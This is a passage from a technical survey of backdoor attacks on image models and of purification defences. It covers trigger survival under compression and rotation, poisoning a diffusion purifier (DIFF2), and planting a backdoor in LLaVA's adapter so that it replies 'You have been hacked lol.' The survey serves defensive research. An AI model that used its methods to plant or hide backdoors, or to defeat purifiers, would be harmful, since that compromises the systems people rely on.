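In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), Li and colleagues study an attacker who only publishes a poisoned dataset and so cannot add a term to the victim's training loss. They assume that everyone stores and sends images in compressed form, so the victim never trains on the attacker's original pixels.

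Many invisible triggers fail under these conditions because they consist of fine detail that compression discards. With a neural-network compressor, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.5% for FTrojan, which slightly changes selected frequencies, and 44.2% for BppAttack. It was still 77.6% for WaNet, which bends the image and so also moves its larger shapes. On traffic signs, the clean-label trigger of Zeng and colleagues reached only 17.3%, although they had argued that any attempt to remove it would damage accuracy first because its features are as persistent as those of real objects. The compressor probably removed high-frequency detail, which they noted is plentiful in the trigger's basic version.

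The 2026 study also tests an attacker who controls how the poisoned files are compressed. Many compressors can use more of the file for chosen parts of a picture, and the attacker uses this to protect the trigger's fine detail. This is called reactivation. The victim opens the files with standard software. ASR on CIFAR-10 rose to 94.9% for FTrojan, 96.2% for BppAttack and 98.4% for WaNet. The clean-label trigger recovered only to 50.3%.

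Part of this success evidently comes from the uneven compression, which works as a trigger itself even though the researchers had compressed the clean images with similar masks to prevent this. When they left out the original trigger but kept the uneven compression, ASR was still between 41% and 48%, compared with 84% to 94% for the full attack. Without either, it was below 1%. They still conclude that reactivation mainly preserves the original trigger.

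The other method, adaptation, deliberately makes some areas of the picture slightly sharper than others, for instance in a chessboard layout, without adding a pattern. The classifier learns this uneven sharpness as the trigger. ASR was above 99% on three datasets with four network designs, and the files were only about 3% larger than normal.

A defender can compress every image once more. The table shows ASR on GTSRB, in per cent, after an extra round of JPEG compression.

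| Attack | No extra compression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, reactivated | 89.3 | 25.6 | 17.9 | 10.8 |
| Adaptation, 8 × 8 squares | 100 | 96.6 | 88.9 | 73.3 |
| Adaptation, 2 × 2 squares | 100 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 79.6 |

The reactivated trigger survived the compression that the attacker had planned for but failed under another. Compression at quality 75 stopped most of these attacks and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. The adapted trigger was much harder to stop. It still worked on roughly three in four images at quality 50, which lowered clean accuracy by six to nine points, and its attack success rate was 98.7% after a 3 × 3 Gaussian blur.

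That toughness makes the trigger easier to detect. A simple detector trained on the frequencies of known examples was right 86.9% of the time for the coarser 2 × 2 layout, which survived compression better, and 71.0% of the time for the 8 × 8 layout. Guessing would give 50%. The detector did less well on a layout it had not trained on, so it is less useful to a defender who doesn't know the pattern.

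### When the transformation is the trigger

*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) challenges geometric defences more directly by using a rotation of 16 degrees or a shift of six pixels to the right as the trigger. A defence has no added pattern to displace or erase, and a slightly tilted road sign does not look suspicious. The other training images keep their true labels and receive smaller random rotations or shifts, of up to 10 degrees or three pixels, so that the classifier does not treat every small rotation or shift as the trigger.

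The attack success rate was above 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Rotation lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on GTSRB. Xu and colleagues also photographed real traffic signs with a phone. The classifier returned "speed limit 30" for every sign photographed at the chosen angle and the true label for those at other angles. The angle does not have to be exact, however, since nearby angles also activated the backdoor fairly often.

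They tested the attack against defences that repair the model or reconstruct the trigger, but not against any that transform the input. Judging by the geometry, ShrinkPad would probably not work well against it. On a 32-pixel image, ShrinkPad-4 shrinks the image and moves its centre by at most two pixels in each direction. An object the attacker has shifted by six pixels ends up between 3.25 and 7.25 pixels off centre, always outside the three-pixel range that the classifier learned to treat as normal. ShrinkPad doesn't rotate images at all, and in the REFINE experiments of 2025 the rotation attack still had a 100% success rate against it.

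Rotating each image at random would interfere with that attack, but it would also produce the trigger by accident. Suppose the backdoor responds to angles within two degrees of 16, and the defender picks an angle between −20 and 20 degrees. After the rotation, 10% of triggered images would still have the right tilt, but so would 10% of upright clean images, which would then receive the attacker's label. Straightening each image to a standard position would avoid this for images such as traffic signs, which have an obvious upright position. It would be less useful for images that don't, such as a frog photographed from above.

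### What defenders can still do

Randomness alone does not stop these attacks. ShrinkPad already chooses its positions at random, so an attacker can't predict which one the defender will use for an image, but a backdoor trained on the whole range of positions can still work.

Shrinking images beyond the range the attacker trained on works better. In 2020, Li and colleagues trained triggers to survive shrinking by up to four pixels, and ASR dropped sharply once the defender shrank images by more than that. They did not report CA at these larger settings. The attacker can respond by training on a wider range. When Li and colleagues tried this against ShrinkPad-4, the ASR of the two patch attacks stayed at about 100%, while the label-consistent attack weakened because it had too few poisoned images. The defender is at a disadvantage because it must stop where the classifier no longer recognises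 the content, while the attacker's training images have no such limit unless someone inspects them.

Defenders can also use a transformation that the attacker did not expect. The PhysicalBA trigger tolerates shifts, but a plain blur that Shi and colleagues tested in 2023 cut its ASR to about 1% on CIFAR-10. The blur also halved CA on that dataset, and it worked less well on Imagenette.

With compression, it is harder to predict how much a defender gains by using a method the attacker didn't train for. Triggers trained to survive only JPEG still worked on 66% to 72% of images compressed as JPEG2000 or WebP. But when Li and colleagues tuned the clean-label trigger to one neural compressor, its ASR rose from 23.5% to 67.5% with that compressor and was only 11.1% with another.

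Choosing one of several transformations at random for each image only averages their attack success rates (ASRs). Using ShrinkPad on half the images and blur on the other half would leave PhysicalBA with an ASR of about 46% on CIFAR-10. Applying all the transformations in sequence, as DeepSweep does, could stop more triggers, but the damage to clean images also accumulates.

The defender has an advantage in timing because the attacker has to decide during training which changes the trigger should survive, while the defender can choose a transformation after receiving the classifier and replace it later. By then, the attacker can alter the trigger but not what the classifier has learned. This helps only as long as the defender's choice is hard to guess, but few operations disturb triggers while preserving the image's content.

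### A test of the two explanations

An experiment could test whether transformations remove triggers because the triggers are inherently fragile or because attackers did not prepare for the transformations. It would let the attacker train against the exact transformation that the defender will use. It should limit the number of poisoned images and the visibility of the trigger, and include both attackers who control the training and attackers who only supply data. If some transformation still kept ASR low with little loss of CA, this would show that the triggers are inherently fragile. If every transformation failed, the attackers' lack of preparation would be the explanation, and the useful result would be the number of poisoned images needed to defeat each transformation.

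A second round should keep the transformation secret until training is over and draw it from several families, such as shifts, rotations, blurs and compressors. This would measure how much protection the secrecy provides. Both rounds should report PA and check that the attack still works after the transformations used in training. That check would have exposed a PhysicalBA classifier that had never learned to handle shifted images.

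## Triggers that survive generative purification, and attacks on the purifier

Attackers can design a trigger to survive shifting or compression because they know in advance what these operations do to it. Generative purifiers seem harder to prepare for because they have learned what natural images look like, and an artificial trigger should not fit that pattern. Shi and colleagues designed ZIP on this assumption, and Sun and colleagues make it about their autoencoder.

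Generative purification may not remove a trigger that occurs naturally in images. An attacker can also evade purification by training the classifier on purified images or by tampering with the generative model.

### What the generator has to tell apart

Let g be the information that a purifier keeps from the input, such as a blurred copy. Let x be the clean picture and x′ the same picture with the trigger. For an ideal generator, Bayes' rule gives the odds of drawing the trigger:

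P(x′|g) / P(x|g) = [P(x′) / P(x)] · [P(g|x′) / P(g|x)]

The first ratio on the right is the generative prior, which measures how much rarer the triggered picture is among natural images. The second measures how much better the triggered picture fits the blurred copy. Suppose it fits 100 times better. If the trigger is a mosaic patch that makes a portrait a million times rarer, the odds of drawing it are 1 to 10,000, and the patch disappears. But if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, which one portrait in 20 shows, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of drawing them. Real diffusion models only approximate this calculation, but they make the same trade-off between rarity and fit.

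The BDMAE experiments of 2023 give some idea of how well a prior works on its own. Sun and colleagues pasted one of five small icons onto photographs of faces and tested a version of the defence that used only the image-based score, which compares a picture with its restoration. ASR ranged from 4.8% to 44.1%, although all the icons were the same size. With only the label-based score, which records whether the classifier's answer changes, ASR was between 0.1% and 7.5%. On ten ImageNet classes, the image-based version left ASR between 20% and 44% for six triggers.

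So on these images BDMAE finds triggers mostly from the classifier's outputs. ZIP and BDFirewall never query the classifier, so they don't have that evidence.

### Triggers that belong in the picture

In the 2025 BDFirewall paper, Li and colleagues tested their defence against three attacks that they expected to defeat it because the triggers pass for natural content. PhysicalBA uses the patch trained to survive transformations, and ReFool adds a faint reflection, as if the photograph had been taken through a window. Only the third attack, the backdoor triggered by green cars, defeated the defence.

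The researchers were surprised that BDFirewall stopped the other two, and concluded that a patch or a reflection still differs in meaning from the picture it is added to. There is a simpler explanation for the reflection, since BDFirewall's last tier uses the same light noise that disabled reflections in the SampDetox tests. If this is right, stopping the reflection did not depend on a difference in meaning.

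The green car differs because the attacker adds nothing to the image. A perfect restoration returns the same green car, and the classifier mislabels it again. To disable the backdoor, a purifier would have to change the car's colour. The label "car" would still be correct, but restoring the image doesn't require that change. Greyscale conversion removes the paint colour, but a generator that then recolours the picture may make the car green again. Discarding colour would also reduce accuracy on traffic signs, where colour carries meaning.

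Li and colleagues reply that such attacks have limited use, since they work only on one subclass of images and cannot be stamped on arbitrary ones. This is a fair point about green cars, but it is much weaker for things people can wear. Sunglasses fit on any face, and they were among the objects that worked as triggers in the physical experiments of 2020. BDFirewall's first tier might still catch a dark pair, since its training shapes include plain-coloured patches, but it would then also repaint the faces of everyone who wears sunglasses for ordinary reasons. The harm would depend on how well the classifier could still recognise those people.

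### Training the backdoor on purified images

Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about ZIP and can run it, which is realistic because ZIP uses a public diffusion model. The attacker stamps the trigger on 5% of the training images, purifies them with ZIP, gives them the target label and puts them back. The classifier then trains from scratch. At test time, the attacker stamps the original trigger on an image, and the defender's purifier converts it into the form the classifier has learned.

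The attacker's version of ZIP combined blur and greyscale. The table shows the results when the defender used the same version, a different version or another defence. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

| Defence at test time | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 / 76.1 / 24.0 | 85.4 / 48.3 / 21.8 |
| ShrinkPad | 69.3 / 70.4 / 10.3 | 75.1 / 47.1 / 11.7 |
| Blur without restoration | 80.6 / 70.7 / 31.4 | 78.5 / 37.0 / 63.6 |
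| ZIP, blur and greyscale | 58.0 / 28.0 / 79.9 | 75.8 / 33.0 / 75.2 |
| ZIP, blur only | 82.4 / 77.3 / 18.5 | 81.6 / 51.3 / 28.8 |
| ZIP, greyscale only | 63.3 / 32.9 / 73.5 | 73.8 / 36.2 / 40.7 |

When the attacker and defender used the same purifier, ASR was 79.9% for BadNets and 75.2% for the blended trigger. A user with no defence would have been far safer, with ASRs of 24.0% and 21.8%. The attacker could probably remove this advantage by adding some ordinary triggered images to the training set.

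Shi and colleagues advise defenders to vary the transformation, since an attacker may not know which one is in use. Their results only partly support this advice. Switching to blur alone reduced ASR to 18.5% and 28.8%, but switching to greyscale alone left BadNets at 73.5%. A defender who picked one of the three versions at random for each image would face an average ASR of about 57% for BadNets and 48% for the blended trigger. An attacker could also purify some of the poisoned images with each version. Poisoning 5% of a training set the size of CIFAR-10 means purifying 2,500 images, which takes less than an hour at about one second per image.

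ShrinkPad had the lowest ASR for both triggers, and it may have stopped nearly all of the attacks if we discount images that really belong to the target class. However, it lowered CA by more than ten points, and no defence in the table achieved a PA much above 50% for the blended trigger.

### What the classifier learned from those images

The fall in CA suggests that the BadNets classifier learned more than the remains of the patch. CA was 58.0% with the matching purifier, whereas ZIP gave 79.0% against an ordinary BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, which appears to be the dataset used here too. In the published procedure, the attacker purifies only the poisoned images. Every purified image in the training set therefore has the attacker's label, and the classifier can learn to treat the purifier's traces, such as slightly altered colours, as a trigger. Clean images acquire the same traces when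 the defender purifies them, so the classifier may give them the attacker's label too.

This would also explain why greyscale alone did so badly. CA was low in both tests with greyscale but normal in the test with blur alone, so the traces probably came from the greyscale step. More of the blended trigger survives purification, which gives the classifier something else to learn. With that trigger, CA with the matching purifier was no lower than against the ordinary attack.

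The traces cannot account for the whole effect on BadNets. With a CA of 58.0%, the classifier got 42% of clean images wrong. Even if it gave the attacker's label to all of these and to every image of the target class, only about 52% of clean images would receive that label, compared with an ASR of 79.9% on triggered images. The remains of the patch must have contributed at least the other 28 points. In their 2020 ShrinkPad experiments, Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by transforming the clean training images as well. The same control would show how much of the attack on ZIP depends on the trigger. It would also make the backdoor stealthier, because purified clean images would still be classified correctly.

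### DIFF2: a purifier with its own backdoor

Training a diffusion model is expensive, so most defenders download one that someone may have tampered with. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind called DIFF2. In its experiments, the purifier has a backdoor but the classifier does not.

The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The attacker computes it to mislead a classifier they have access to, hoping it will also mislead the victim's. A normal diffusion model would remove the pattern along with the noise, so the attacker trains the model further until it keeps the pattern when restoring triggered images but still restores ordinary images as before. In terms of the odds above, the attacker has changed the prior so that the trigger counts as natural.

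The next table shows the results with the usual form of diffusion model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the attacker's chosen label. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, here sorted into eight classes by features such as smiling. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
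| Untargeted ASR, normal purifier | 11.6 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Untargeted ASR, backdoored purifier | 81.7 | 94.1 | 70.5 |
| Targeted ASR, normal purifier | 10.4 | 0.8 | 18.7 |
| Targeted ASR, backdoored purifier | 78.4 | 77.2 | 62.1 |
| Clean accuracy, normal purifier | 89.2 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored purifier | 89.0 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the normal purifier removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, since its untargeted ASR of 11.6% is barely higher than the 10.8% error rate on clean images. With the backdoored purifier, about four in five attacks succeeded. A user testing the backdoored purifier would notice almost no difference on clean images and little on ordinary adversarial examples, where accuracy fell by at most three points.

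When Li and colleagues raised the noise from 25 steps to 125, ASR stayed at about 78%. SampDetox uses a similar range, up to 120 steps. The attack's success depended more on the classifier. A pattern computed with a ResNet-18 worked well on other convolutional networks, but its targeted ASR against a vision transformer was 10.4%, no better than with a normal purifier. Adding a transformer to the classifiers used to compute the pattern raised this to 36.5%.

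In this main version, the purifier preserves an attack already in the image. The researchers also built a version in which the purifier creates the attack. The trigger is an ordinary 5 × 5 patch that does not mislead the classifier by itself, and the diffusion model adds the misleading changes during purification. Targeted ASR was 73.8% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 80.6% and training often collapsed, so a careful user is more likely to notice the attack.

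An attacker can compromise the purifier without supplying the model, by poisoning the data used to fine-tune it. When a victim fine-tuned a clean diffusion model on data in which 1% of the images carried the trigger, untargeted ASR reached 74.9%, and it still reached 41.5% when only 0.3% did. This complicates the advice to fine-tune a public model on images from the task, which greatly raised SampDetox's clean accuracy on faces. Those images need to come from a source the defender trusts.

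DIFF2's results concern adversarial examples and clean classifiers, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to backdoor purifiers. SampDetox and the last tier of BDFirewall seem the most exposed because they add noise part of the way and then remove it, as in these experiments. ZIP starts from pure noise and uses a blurred guide, and the blurring would remove much of a fine pattern before it reached the diffusion model. However, an attacker who controls both the classifier and the purifier has an easier task, because the purifier only needs to preserve a trigger that the classifier already responds to.

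### Checking the purifier

Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including a limit on how far the purified image may differ from the input. The ASR was still about 86% with this limit, which is unsurprising when the trigger is already in the input. The tighter of two limits also reduced accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples to 33.4%.

Adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on deliberately misleading images, worked much better at first. On a ResNet-50, it reduced untargeted ASR to 22.2%, about two points above the classifier's ordinary error rate. But ASR rose to 49.5% when the attacker computed a stronger pattern using a classifier trained in the same way. The defence also lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, and someone who rents a classifier cannot retrain it.

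Their most useful proposal tests the diffusion model itself. It relies on the fact that heavy noise makes clean and triggered images nearly indistinguishable:

1. Take a set of clean images and add noise for about 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of them is left.
2. Let the diffusion model draw new pictures from the result.
3. Classify the pictures and compute the entropy of the labels, H = −Σ pₖ·log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of pictures with label k.

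A normal model should generate varied images, while a backdoored one tends to generate images containing the trigger, which mostly receive the attacker's label. If ten labels are equally common, their entropy H is 2.30. If 80% of the images received one label and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine, H would be 0.94.

The researchers compared ten normal models with ten backdoored ones, using 100 images in each trial. Targeted backdoors were easy to distinguish, but the entropies for untargeted ones overlapped with those of normal models. The test also misses triggers that do not mislead the classifier on their own, such as the 5 × 5 patch. It needs only black-box access to the classifier, so a defender with some clean images could run it before using a downloaded model. But if the classifier also has a backdoor, its labels are less trustworthy.

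### Defences and prepared attackers

The 2023 paper on BDMAE reports no test with an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker would have to defeat both of BDMAE's scores, using a trigger that resembles the surrounding image and a classifier that responds to any visible part of the trigger. The fragmented input-aware trigger comes closest to this and was already among the hardest for BDMAE.

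BDFirewall's main comparison covers 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, all older than the defence. SampDetox did poorly against several of these attacks, so an attacker would have little need to design a new one to defeat it. BDFirewall did well, but its networks learned from artificial patches and blended patterns, and an attacker who knew this could look for triggers unlike either. REFINE is more reassuring on this point because its designers did test it against an attacker who imitated the defence.

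### Experiments that would decide the question

To test whether a generative prior distinguishes triggers from ordinary image content, researchers could train backdoors on matched pairs of triggers. One would be a familiar object, such as a pair of glasses, and the other a meaningless pattern with the same size, contrast, smoothness and position. If purification removed both equally well, the prior would matter less than the trigger's physical properties. If the glasses survived far more often, the prior would distinguish only artificial triggers. Researchers could also count how often the object is still visible after purification, to tell whether the trigger was removed or only damaged.

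Researchers should repeat the attack on ZIP with purified clean images in the training set, with ordinary and purified triggers together, and with an attacker who uses several versions of the purifier. The defender should then use a version the attacker has never seen. A low ASR with a high PA under those conditions would justify the advice to vary the transformation.

DIFF2 still needs to be tested with a tampered diffusion model inside ZIP, SampDetox and BDFirewall, in front of classifiers with and without backdoors. If ZIP's blurred guide kept ASR low, defenders could use downloaded diffusion models with more confidence. Otherwise, they would have to vet the purifier as carefully as the classifier.

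## Purification for object detectors, vision-language models and image generators

A classifier gives an image one label, so a purifier can redraw a truck's wheels or move the truck a few pixels without changing the label. Other systems depend on more of the image. An object detector has to locate every object, a vision-language model may have to answer a question about a small detail, and a super-resolution model passes the purifier's changes on to its output. Most tests of purifiers on these systems date from 2026, and findings from small classifiers apply only partly to them.

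### Why boxes are easy to spoil

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A box usually counts as correct if the class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The usual summary is mean average precision (mAP), which penalises missed objects and false boxes and averages the result over all classes.

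If redrawing shifts a 100 × 100 pixel object two pixels to the right and two down, the shifted box still has an IoU of 0.92 with the true one. For a 10 × 10 object, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.47, and the detection counts as a miss. Blurring also harms small objects most, since an 8 × 8 blur reduces a distant pedestrian to a few blocks of colour and the generator has to fill in the missing detail.

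Attackers also have more options, since a trigger can make the detector mislabel objects, overlook them or report objects that do not exist. Mild filters do little against these attacks. In *AnywhereDoor* (2025), JPEG compression, a mean filter and a median filter each kept mAP on clean images within one point of the original 53.1%, but none lowered the ASR of an attack that makes objects vanish. The mean and median filters each raised it from 97.5% to 99.7%.

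### ODPure: voting across 45 restored copies

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, start from an observation about damaged images. Real objects become harder to detect under every kind of corruption, whereas a trigger fails under some kinds and survives others. Defocus blur cut the ASR of one disappearance attack from 99.9% to 34.5%, while a change of contrast barely affected it. Their defence, which needs only the detector's outputs, works as follows:

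1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at three strengths each.
2. Restore every copy with DiffBIR, a public model that first removes the damage and then uses Stable Diffusion to add sharp detail.
3. Run the detector on all 45 copies and pool the boxes.
4. Within each class, group boxes that nearly coincide. The distance between two boxes is 1 − IoU plus the normalised distance between their centres, and boxes within 0.5 of each other are neighbours. Discard boxes that do not belong to a dense group, which requires at least ten neighbouring boxes.
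5. Return the most confident box from each group.

This table gives the results on COCO, a large set of photos of everyday scenes, for the detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Detector | mAP, clean images | mAP, triggered, no defence | mAP, ODPure | ASR, no defence | ASR, ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | YOLOv5 | 52.8 | 0.4 | 52.0 | 94.6 | 1.5 |
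| Wrong label | Faster R-CNN | 49.7 | 6.3 | 47.0 | 91.9 | 16.3 |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 99.9 | 25.4 |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 50.9 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 81.7 | 28.0 |
| False object | YOLOv5 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| False object | Faster R-CNN | 48.9 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 95.4 | 0.0 |

The voting rule helps explain why disappearance is the hardest attack to undo. Voting can discard a false box that appears in only a few copies, but it can recover a missing object only if the trigger fails in enough copies.

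The mAP with ODPure was evidently measured on triggered images, so it corresponds to PA rather than CA. It is still encouraging for clean images, because redrawn scenes scored about as well as untouched ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to image enhancement, but pooling the restored copies probably matters more, because YOLOv5's mAP on COCO under the disappearance attack was only 45.9% when they used one copy at random.

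ZIP, which blurs an image once and redraws it with a diffusion model, stopped the wrong-label attack on YOLOv5 almost as well as ODPure, with an ASR of 2.8%, but its mAP was only 30.6%, compared with 52.0% for ODPure. A gentler blur might have preserved more bounding boxes, but it might also have raised the ASR. ODPure avoids this trade-off by using far more computation. It takes about 15 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090, which is acceptable for an offline safety audit but too slow for a moving car.

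Zeng and colleagues also tested ODPure on two triggers they expected to be harder to remove, a Poké Ball sticker and a plain white square. Averaged over the three attacks, both detectors and two datasets, ODPure left an ASR of 25% for the sticker and 52% for the square, compared with 11% for the chessboard. They write in the main text that ODPure cut the white square's ASR by more than 60%, but the largest relative cut in their detailed results is 56%. Classifier tests had already shown that flat patches survive blurring and redrawing better than fine patterns, and this holds for detectors too.

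The white-square results also show that mAP can hide a successful attack. On COCO, ODPure raised YOLOv5's mAP from 4.5% to 44.6%, but the wrong-label attack still succeeded 62.3% of the time. Because ODPure groups each class separately, it can return both "dog" and the attacker's "person" for the same animal. The false boxes then lower the score for "person", which is only one of the 80 classes averaged in COCO's mAP.

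### CLIP: one easy dataset and one hard one

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It classifies a picture by finding the class description with the closest embedding. BadCLIP, a 2024 attack, plants a backdoor while adapting CLIP's text prompts to a new task. Its trigger is a nearly invisible change to the image.

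Yu and colleagues tested six purifiers against it, including their own SemPurify, which redraws a blurred image with guidance from an image tagger. Caltech101 contains images of many unrelated kinds of object, and OxfordPets contains images of cat and dog breeds. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Caltech101 | OxfordPets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 / 2.6 / 98.3 | 96.0 / 5.5 / 99.3 |
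| ShrinkPad | 91.7 / 91.0 / 0.9 | 93.4 / 51.3 / 47.9 |
| BDMAE | 86.2 / 58.0 / 35.6 | 86.8 / 49.0 / 49.3 |
| ZIP | 90.7 / 90.7 / 1.1 | 90.2 / 90.4 / 5.7 |
| DataElixir | 90.4 / 91.3 / 0.3 | 95.0 / 91.4 / 6.3 |
| SampDetox | 90.6 / 91.2 / 0.3 | 89.3 / 92.1 / 4.1 |
| SemPurify | 91.3 / 91.3 / 0.2 | 93.4 / 93.3 / 3.2 |

On Caltech101, shrinking and padding the image was nearly enough to stop the attack. PA for the five defences other than BDMAE differed by less than one point, so the diffusion models added little despite needing much more computation. On OxfordPets, ShrinkPad left almost half the attacks working. One possible reason is that the descriptions of similar breeds have similar embeddings, so even a weakened trigger can push an image into the wrong class. Another is that the attacker optimises the trigger separately for each dataset, and the OxfordPets trigger may be less affected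 by shifting. Testing several independently trained triggers per dataset would help distinguish these explanations.

BDMAE's poor result is consistent with its results on classifiers, since it repairs small regions and this trigger is not confined to one. Redrawing images with ZIP reduced CA less than it had on CIFAR-10, where the average drop was almost 14 points. CA fell by 1.3 points on Caltech101 and by 5.8 on OxfordPets, even though pet breeds differ in small details.

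A purifier can also use CLIP's embeddings to look for the trigger. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes a defence that covers one grid cell of the image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then divides the most sensitive cells into segments and repaints any segment whose removal both moves the embedding and weakens the match with the predicted captions. Over four older attacks on STL-10, a set of small photographs, average ASR fell from 98.4% to 3.2%. Average CA also fell, from 90.0% to 84.0%, perhaps because removing the main object from a clean photograph, such as a dog, can also move the embedding and weaken the caption match, so the defence repaints it.

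Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an ASR of 3.3% against "BadCLIP" on STL-10, but this is a different attack with the same name, so the figure cannot be compared with those in the table.

### Vision-language models: when changing pixels is not enough

A large vision-language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. An image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, a small network called an adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the adapter of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model. They fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, so that the model responded to the trigger with the phrase "You have been hacked lol."

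The CleanSight paper compares its method with five pixel-based defences. The table gives ASR in per cent, averaged over six attacks. VQAv2 and OKVQA test question answering, while COCO and Flickr8k test captioning.

| Defence | VQAv2 | OKVQA | COCO | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 99.6 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| Flip, shrink and rotate | 92.7 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 45.7 |
| BDMAE | 92.4 | 85.0 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
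| SampDetox | 97.5 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| ZIP | 71.3 | 67.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
| CleanSight | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Even the most dependable findings from classifiers did not hold here. Four papers had found that SampDetox disables WaNet's faint warp on CIFAR-10, but in this setting WaNet still had an ASR of 78.5% to 95.7% after SampDetox. BDMAE stops small patches on classifiers, yet the BadNets patch kept an ASR of 27% to 88%.

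On clean inputs, ZIP left the average VQAv2 score almost unchanged and lowered the average COCO caption score by about 5%. On OKVQA, however, the clean score fell from 53% to 16% for one backdoored model and from 67% to 21% for another. Zhang and colleagues examined such drops and found that the models often answered with the attacker's phrase when a defence had transformed a clean image.

### The case for acting on attention

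Zhang and colleagues explain the failures through attention, the weights that set how much each token contributes to the next word. In the middle layers, the image normally receives much less attention than the question. When a trigger is present, attention shifts sharply from the text to the image, which they call attention stealing. If the trigger is a patch, the attention concentrates on the image tokens that contain it.

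In one experiment, they left the trigger's pixels intact and gradually evened out the attention over the visual tokens. The backdoor stopped working once the attention was uniform. CleanSight applies the idea more selectively. For each attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer, it computes:

S = (attention to visual tokens) / (attention to the question's tokens)

CleanSight compares these ratios across three middle layers with their usual values on 200 clean examples. If the ratios deviate from those values more than they do for about 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight blocks the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention. Removing 90% of the visual tokens at random left the attack success rate near 100%, so the choice of tokens matters.

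This is good evidence that the backdoor works through attention, but changing pixels could still stop it, because a purifier that removed the trigger completely would leave nothing to attract the attention. ZIP reduced WaNet's ASR to between 2% and 7% on all four datasets. Its effectiveness also depends on the model, since it left an ASR of 28% for BadNets on InstructBLIP and 98% on Qwen2-VL.

Some of the pixel defences were also at a disadvantage. The blurred image was mixed with the original, which made up 30% of the result. This may have left enough of the trigger to work, since a chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10 had worked perfectly well at a third of its contrast. BDMAE ran without its label-based score, which had found most small triggers on classifiers, because a vision-language model does not return a class label. Poisoning half the examples may also have made the backdoors unusually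 robust. Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight, but not the pixel defences, at lower poisoning rates.

CleanSight needs the model's internal attention weights, so someone who rents a model online cannot use it. A defender who has them may do better to repair the model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, retested CleanSight on COCO captions. It stopped BadNets completely but left an ASR of 11.7% for TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the phrase into an otherwise normal caption. It also made each query 50% slower. Their own method changes the adapter's weights once, in under a minute, and reduced the ASR of both attacks to zero. Three of the researchers also worked on CleanSight, so the test is not fully independent.

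### Super-resolution: the purified image becomes the product

A super-resolution model turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. If a purifier redraws a church's window frame slightly wrong, a classifier still labels the picture "church", but a super-resolution model enlarges the error. ShrinkPad is also a poor choice because its black border and shifted content would appear in the enlarged image.

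Yu and colleagues tested purifiers on a backdoored version of EDSR, a super-resolution model, that outputs the attacker's picture when the input contains the trigger. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. A good purifier gives high clean similarity, which compares the output for a clean input with the true high-resolution picture, and low poison similarity, which compares the output for a triggered input with the attacker's picture.

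| Defence | Clean similarity | Poison similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BDMAE | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ZIP | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| DataElixir | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| SampDetox | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SemPurify | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Every defence suppressed most of the attacker's picture but clearly damaged clean outputs. SemPurify did best on both measures, but even its loss of 0.11 matters when fidelity is the purpose of the system. Neither measure shows whether a triggered input produces the correct picture after purification. A blurred or distorted output could also have a low poison similarity.

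SemPurify restores images with a network trained for super-resolution, so a defender who trusts that network could enlarge the picture with it instead of the suspect model.

### Missing tests

*BadSR* (2025) describes defences for super-resolution as underexplored, and other tasks have received even less attention. Abbasi and colleagues list attacks on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, but none of the experiments above covers it. Redrawing could be especially harmful there, because moving an outline by one pixel changes the correct labels along the whole edge. When the trigger for a text-to-image generator is a word in the prompt, there is no input image to purify.

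The attacks in these tests were also less tailored to the defense than some attacks on classifiers. Zeng and colleagues changed only the trigger's appearance. An attacker could instead train the detector on images that ODPure's restoration model has already processed, as Shi and colleagues did when they tested ZIP on a classifier.

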